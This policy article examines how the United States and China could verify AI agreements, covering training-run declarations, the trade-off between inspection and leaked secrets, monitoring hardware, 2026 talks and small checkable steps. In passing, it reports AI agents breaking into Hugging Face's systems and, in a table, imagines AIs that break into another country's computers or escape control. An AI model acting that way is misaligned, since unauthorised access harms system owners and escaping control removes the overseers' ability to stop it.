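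If each inspection had an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret test (an invented figure), three inspections would expose one 49% of the time and seven would do so 79% of the time. Scientists might be able to estimate such percentages, but no measurement could show which was high enough, so each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five inspections might not have been enough for an agreement. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

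Opponents of a treaty can use genuine doubts to argue against it. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and any other traces the cheat left. Opponents of a full test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

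Any chip register will have gaps, and politicians who oppose an AI treaty could easily cite them as evidence of a secret cluster.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley examines a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covers, and ban larger runs that nobody had declared or monitored. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A technical body run by both countries would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with lists of chips. It could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Both governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

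The two countries could keep building more powerful models, but each would get warning of what the other was about to build. Daley thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last and both wanted to avoid an expensive emergency effort to catch up after a surprise. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give warning, and it would be hard to hold to any other promise for the same reason.

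The United Nations scientific advisory board describes a similar scheme. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notice before letting them use large numbers of chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The scheme would work best for developers that rent their chips, since a company that owns its data centres would be checking its own notice.

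Daley's scheme also relies on each government to enforce its own law. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their review of verification methods doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before the technical limits do. Daley's joint body would partly address this by comparing a government's records with other evidence. It would have to do so during training, because if it discovered a breach after the developer had copied the finished model, the other side would get no warning.

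### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

Daley accepts that new technology can let states verify more while intruding less, but argues that improving one part of a verification system can make another part worse. The software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocent data. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faults could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival that combined either with satellite images and job advertisements might learn when the next model was due. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

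A state that fears spying will hand over less data, leaving its rival with more doubt. Politicians and officials whose consent the treaty needs can then cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

Better inspection software could destroy an agreement if it also extracts more secrets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 a year to the inspected state, which loses secrets worth 7 at each visit and so will accept at most seven visits a year. Each visit has an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret training run. The other state insists on at least a 75% chance of exposing one over the year, which requires at least seven visits, so seven is the only number both states accept. Better software then raises the chance per visit to 30%, and the other state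 needs only four visits. But the inspected state now loses secrets worth 15 at each visit, so it will accept at most three.

| Situation | Visits one state needs | Visits the other accepts | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Better software | 4 | 3 | No |
| Better software, with the loss per visit cut to 12 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| The same, but domestic opponents demand a 90% chance | 7 | 4 | No |

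The third row illustrates what Daley calls filterability. The equipment and procedures should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they weren't meant to see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, a device in a data centre could read detailed records of chip use but report only whether any undeclared run had exceeded the limit. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that anyone could do this for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Filtering can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

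Better monitoring would make agreement easier if it improved detection by more than it increased leaks. Daley gives good reasons to fear the opposite but has no measurements of either effect, so it is too early to say which is more likely for AI. The problem in the fourth row would remain even with perfect filtering, because no technical advance can determine how much doubt a legislature will accept.

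### The case for workable verification

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, although they call the same trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. To address it, they propose that states install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a shared data centre that both sides have checked, where each could run computations on the other's secret data without seeing it. They cite the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

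Their ratings vary a good deal with the kind of agreement. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, because the institution they set up would show all of them how it used the resources. They could also share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender can tolerate the chance of misuse. A system for detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing cannot be verified today but might be after five years of serious effort. Agreements on AI-enabled weapons rate lowest, because verification is very limited now and would still be limited after those five years.

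The United Nations board also proposes data centres that rival states would build and guard jointly. For existing sites, it describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and can report their measurements remotely. These instruments can't measure what happens inside a computation, so they are poor at checking detailed rules but also have less information to leak. In line with Daley's argument, a monitor that could check more would probably be harder for a government to accept.

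Experts whom the board consulted disagree widely about more ambitious hardware. The optimists think states could produce it at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists consider it impossible. Given this disagreement, a government has reason to fund tests before it decides, since tens of millions of dollars is very little compared with what AI companies spend on chips.

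*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three types of nuclear agreement, concludes that with substantial preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed successfully. States would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. They should also set up an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority to close the gaps quickly once the political will exists. This preparation can be slow. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods that negotiators later wrote into the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, and a similar schedule would put an AI agreement around 2046.

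On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on verification through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspectors and embedded evaluators presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and chip registers or network monitors to the third.

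The trade-off would probably affect the three methods differently. An inspector can follow up on something unexpected but may see too much. A cryptographic proof can hide nearly everything, but it can verify only what was specified in advance. Monitoring equipment is useful only if both states trust whoever built it, which may be why the paper emphasizes research and development that both countries can trust. The paper also says that the methods differ in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and involvement from public authorities and industry.

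Similar ideas appear elsewhere in the Chinese debate. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that outsiders do not have to trust developers' records, because cryptographic proofs are already possible. Scholars in both countries may therefore find it fairly easy to agree on a technical agenda, but they cannot commit their governments to it.

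### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China offered to work with the United States on common standards, wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, and objected firmly to American restrictions on its AI industry. China has taken much the same position since.

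Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just met Vice Premier He Lifeng, said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

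Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other.

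Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system requires the two sides to admit that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. It also requires somebody to answer. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

By mid-November the new mechanism was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

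Rival states also have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more alerts. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company, that would clearly have met Triolo's test but might not have met Chan's.

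Neither the US nor the Chinese government can share information about AI incidents that it doesn't have. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper commentary, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs. Until this changes, a government that fails to alert the other to an incident may be concealing it or may not have been told about it.

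Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the broader Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

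The pledge on military decisions is close to the kind of rule that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. Even an inspector inside a command centre could not easily tell whether an officer had weighed a recommendation or just clicked "approve". An unverifiable promise may still influence military training and planning, but it gives a suspicious rival little reassurance.

Trump also opposed global AI rules during the Shenzhen visit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Yet Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

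The Shenzhen meeting was apparently not the follow-up session the governments had promised for November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still gives November as the date of the next dialogue. Its author, Gilad Abiri, suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. On that subject, at least, China already has legal powers and the United States has run voluntary tests.

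### What each side's actions signal

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A day earlier, the State Department had announced an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains, including against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China opposed both the chip rule and what a spokesperson called closed, exclusive groupings. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

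Chip controls are a costly signal because American companies lose sales. They are convincing evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, and Bessent has openly described American laboratories' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the controls are little evidence of how the United States would use a decisive advantage, since a government would restrict chips whether it only wanted to protect itself or hoped to dominate China. Beijing can therefore take the controls as a sign of hostility without being able to prove it.

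Departments within a government can also have different aims. Bessent, who led the AI talks with China, had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down the disagreement. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing attributed the latest controls to divisions within the administration. On that view, friendly talks and tighter restrictions in the same week may reflect the aims of two different departments, and neither the talks nor the restrictions reliably indicate what the president will do.

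China's support for talks is weak evidence of restraint, as cooperation by a rising power usually is, because a country that is behind gains a lot from learning what the leader is doing. Its objections to a slowdown are more revealing, though Beijing may have been objecting either to the slowdown itself or to the chip restrictions proposed with it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's attack on "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei called in September for AI development to slow down. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his proposals a Cold War playbook. But Amodei had also called for the US to keep restricting China's access to chips. The reaction therefore doesn't show whether Beijing would reject a slowdown that applied equally to both countries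 and added no new chip controls, which Washington could find out by offering one.

In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI because they had a growing need to cooperate. Such remarks are easy to make, and China would send a much stronger signal by limiting its own companies. According to Delo, China has sent officials into its AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. These limits would hurt China, which relies on cheap, freely available models to win users abroad. American observers might still suspect that China was keeping its best models for itself, unless it also let someone verify what the laboratories were doing with them.

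Mutual suspicion makes rival states reluctant to admit each other's inspectors. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. As long as the US government believes the accusation, it is unlikely to want Chinese inspectors near an American laboratory's models.

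The chip dispute raises a similar problem for monitoring hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, focusing on methods that could be ready in about a year. It suggests that these could also help monitor future international agreements. But China has good reason to refuse a device that reports a chip's location to Washington, because the device would help enforce an embargo as well as a treaty. It might accept the device under a treaty if chips in American data centres carried it too and reported to the joint body. The checks will also cover less of China's computing power as it turns to its own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence.

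### Small steps that each side could check

Rival states could start much smaller measures without settling the chip dispute. The safest would reveal little that the other side doesn't already know, or would let it use evidence it already has.

| Step | What the other state could check | What it might learn besides |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced test calls on the incident channel | Whether a qualified person answers, and how quickly | Almost nothing |
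| Alerts when one country's AI breaks into the other's computers | Whether the alerts match the break-ins it detects itself | Which models escaped control |
| Lists of AI data centres above 10 megawatts | Whether satellite images show the same sites | The purpose of sites it could already see |
| A cryptographic fingerprint of each declaration of a large run, with the text to follow a year later | Whether the declaration existed when the run began | Nothing until the text arrives |
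| Joint tests of monitoring equipment on a harmless model | Whether the equipment works and what it leaks | Flaws in the equipment, which both need to know |

Test calls could begin as soon as both governments had assigned staff. If nobody answered, the calling government would know within minutes that the channel was merely symbolic.

Alerts would be more informative because an honest one is embarrassing to send and the country that suffered the break-in may find out anyway. If that country independently detects half of all such incidents, a government that concealed four would have a 94% chance of being caught at least once, since 0.5⁴ is about 6%. The real chance would probably be lower, because governments would be most tempted to conceal the incidents that are hardest to detect. A government could also blame a company for failing to report an incident, so both countries have a reason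 to require such reports by law.

Fingerprints would keep the training run secret, so they would give the rival no warning of it. After a year, the rival could compare the declaration with the resulting model. If several declarations proved accurate, the two governments might be willing to shorten the delay to six months or one month.

Joint tests probably offer the most for verification itself. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo proposes as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter. It is working on a pilot that reruns parts of a computation on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes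 its results, including the failures.

Chinese officials have no particular reason to believe results from either company, so Chinese engineers would have to help design the tests and attack the equipment themselves. Joint tests would also give both sides measured rates of detection and leakage to argue over, instead of worst cases imagined by a treaty's opponents. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint test would not commit either government to limit its AI, and Trump and Xi could order one when they meet at the G20 summit expected in Miami in December.
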